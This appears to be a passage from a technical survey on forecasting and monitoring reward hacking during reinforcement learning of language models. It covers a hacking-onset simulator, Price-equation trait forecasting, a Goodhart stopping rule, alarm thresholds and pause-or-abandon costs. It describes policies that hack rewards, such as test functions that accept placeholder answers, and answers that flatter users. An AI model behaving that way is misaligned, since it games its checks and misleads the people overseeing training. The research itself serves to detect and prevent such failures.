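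| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for the 20th percentile of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |

Onset here is the first step at which at least half of the answers show reward hacking. If the median onset is step 200, an error of 11.3% is about 23 steps. A cautious team cares most about early onsets, but the simulator was hardly better than five real runs at estimating the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached onset.

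The forecasts did help the researchers choose better prompt orders. They used the simulator to select four, then ran real training with them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than under four simpler orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher.

*SimHack* measures timing errors but not false alarms. It treats a run that never reaches 50% as if onset came at the last step, so the results don't show how often the simulator predicts hacking that never happens.

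The method also needs a way to detect hacks, because its only input from training is a count of labelled answers. For the first loophole, the researchers checked whether the policy's own `run_tests()` accepted a placeholder that always returned 0, or rejected a known correct solution. No program can label a flattering answer or a missing safety warning as reliably. A language-model judge could supply the labels in RLHF, but the forecast would then miss any hack that fooled the judge. The simulator also needs reference runs on the same pool of prompts, so it can't forecast a loophole that first appears in the target run.

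### Explaining a change and forecasting one

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can be any scorable feature of a policy's behaviour, such as flattery. The stated aim is to identify the causes of misaligned traits so that developers can address them. The framework is designed to explain changes in a trait, and using it to forecast them requires an assumption about how long the measured pressures will last.

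The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows the difference. Let $s$ be an answer's trait score and $w$ its probability after an update divided by its probability before. In the simplest case, where each answer's trait score is fixed, the change in the average trait is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(w, s)$$

The equation is exact, but $w$ is known only after the update. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the approach on an artificial trait that correlated with rewarded quality but earned no reward itself. Over repeated GRPO updates, the changes given by the equation closely tracked the trait's actual level.

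To look ahead, one can replace $w$ with something that the software computes before the update. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by about $1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ a small step size, the trait changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, s)$. For a trait that a share $p$ of answers have, and whose average advantage is $\delta$ higher than that of the rest, this comes to

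$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the growth per step is $0.045\eta$ when 10% of answers flatter the user and $0.125\eta$ when half do. A trait that no answer shows can't grow, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also points out.

This forecast covers a single step. Extending it to a hundred steps assumes that $\delta$ stays constant, but the reward model will be scoring different text by then. A team could still log the covariance of the advantage with praise or length at every step. If the covariance stayed positive, the team could tell that training favours the trait while it is still rare, but not whether the trait harms the answers.

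### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes every policy a point in a space and every reward a direction. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, and $\alpha$ the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. The policy's direction is then at most $\alpha + \theta$ away from the true reward. True reward keeps rising as long as that sum is below 90°, so the rule is to stop when

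$$\alpha \ge 90^\circ - \theta$$

Early in training, the policy can move straight along the proxy and $\alpha$ is small. The angle $\alpha$ grows when the policy reaches a limit, such as already taking an action every time, and has to improve the proxy less directly. On the reward curve, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls to $\sin\theta$ times its maximum, which is half the maximum when $\theta$ is 30° and 87% when $\theta$ is 60°.

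The guarantee assumes a finite set of situations and actions, a policy that always takes the steepest available path, and a known upper limit on the angle $\theta$. The last assumption is the main obstacle in RLHF, because measuring $\theta$ requires the true reward. A team could guess a large angle to be safe, but it would then stop early and give up real improvements. The argument is still a reason to be more careful once further gains in proxy reward require much more drift.

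### Choosing a threshold and how long to wait

An alarm that checks a signal at every step has many chances to be wrong. If random noise crosses the threshold at one step in 1,000, a healthy run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Teams should therefore choose the threshold based on the share of healthy runs that trigger the alarm, rather than the share of steps.

Persistence rules reduce these false alarms by requiring the signal to stay past its threshold for several steps. If the noise at each step were independent, requiring two steps in a row would cut the 63% to about 0.1%. The benefit is smaller in practice because the policy changes slowly, and so do the signals, so one high reading tends to follow another. Persistence rules filter out brief spikes, but gradual drift in a healthy run can still trigger a false alarm.

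Waiting for confirmation also shortens the advance warning. A rule that requires ten high readings goes off nine steps after the first, which would leave 6 of the 15 steps of warning in Verma's search-agent runs. Some failures happen too fast for any wait. In round 5 of *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, one oversized update at step 20 left the policy with almost no gradient from step 21 onwards. Sudden jumps therefore need a limit that acts immediately, ideally by blocking the update, while alarms for slow trends can wait for confirmation.

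The baseline for the threshold should come from earlier healthy runs with the same setup. Using the run's own first steps is simpler but can fail. The entropy of one of Verma's search agents had collapsed by step 30, so an alarm that treated the first 50 steps as normal would have included the collapse in its baseline.

### Combining signals

Combining signals can reduce both misses and false alarms. For example, if three independent signals each catch 60% of failing runs and go off in 10% of healthy ones, an alarm that requires at least two of them would catch about 65% of failing runs and go off in about 3% of healthy ones.

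| Rule | Failing runs caught | Healthy runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 3% |

Requiring two signals is better than relying on one by both measures, but only because the signals are independent. If all three always went off together, every rule would perform the same as one signal alone. Latent outliers and the last-layer confidence width, for instance, would probably go off together. Signals of different kinds, such as a held-out reward model, answer length and the training-inference mismatch, should make a better set. But they also detect different failures, so requiring agreement could miss a failure that only one of them detects.

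### A needless stop or a late one

How sensitive the alarm should be depends on what it triggers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across reinforcement learning steps, and using them in decisions about whether to continue or modify training. Let $C$ be the cost of acting when the run is healthy, and $L$ the loss that acting prevents when the run is failing. If $p$ is the probability of failure given the alarm, acting pays when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

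$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a failing run would waste 2,000 GPU-hours without intervention. Pausing a healthy run for extra human ratings wastes the equivalent of 100 GPU-hours, so a pause is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 5%. Abandoning a healthy run wastes the equivalent of 5,000, so it is worthwhile only above 71%. If one run in ten fails, about 19% of alarms from Zhao's monitor would be true, which is enough to justify pausing a run but not abandoning it. A sensible system therefore sets a much higher threshold for abandoning a run than for pausing it.

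The lead also has to be longer than the check takes. If a run completes 500 steps a day and human ratings take two days, a failure that comes less than 1,000 steps after the warning will happen before the ratings arrive, unless someone pauses the run.

Saved checkpoints reduce the harm from a late alarm. If a team with a checkpoint from near the peak notices 150 steps later that performance has fallen, it loses only the computation for those steps. That is enough if the team only wants the best policy from the run. To continue training, it also has to fix the cause, because going back to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent the collapse in Dong and colleagues' unstable runs.
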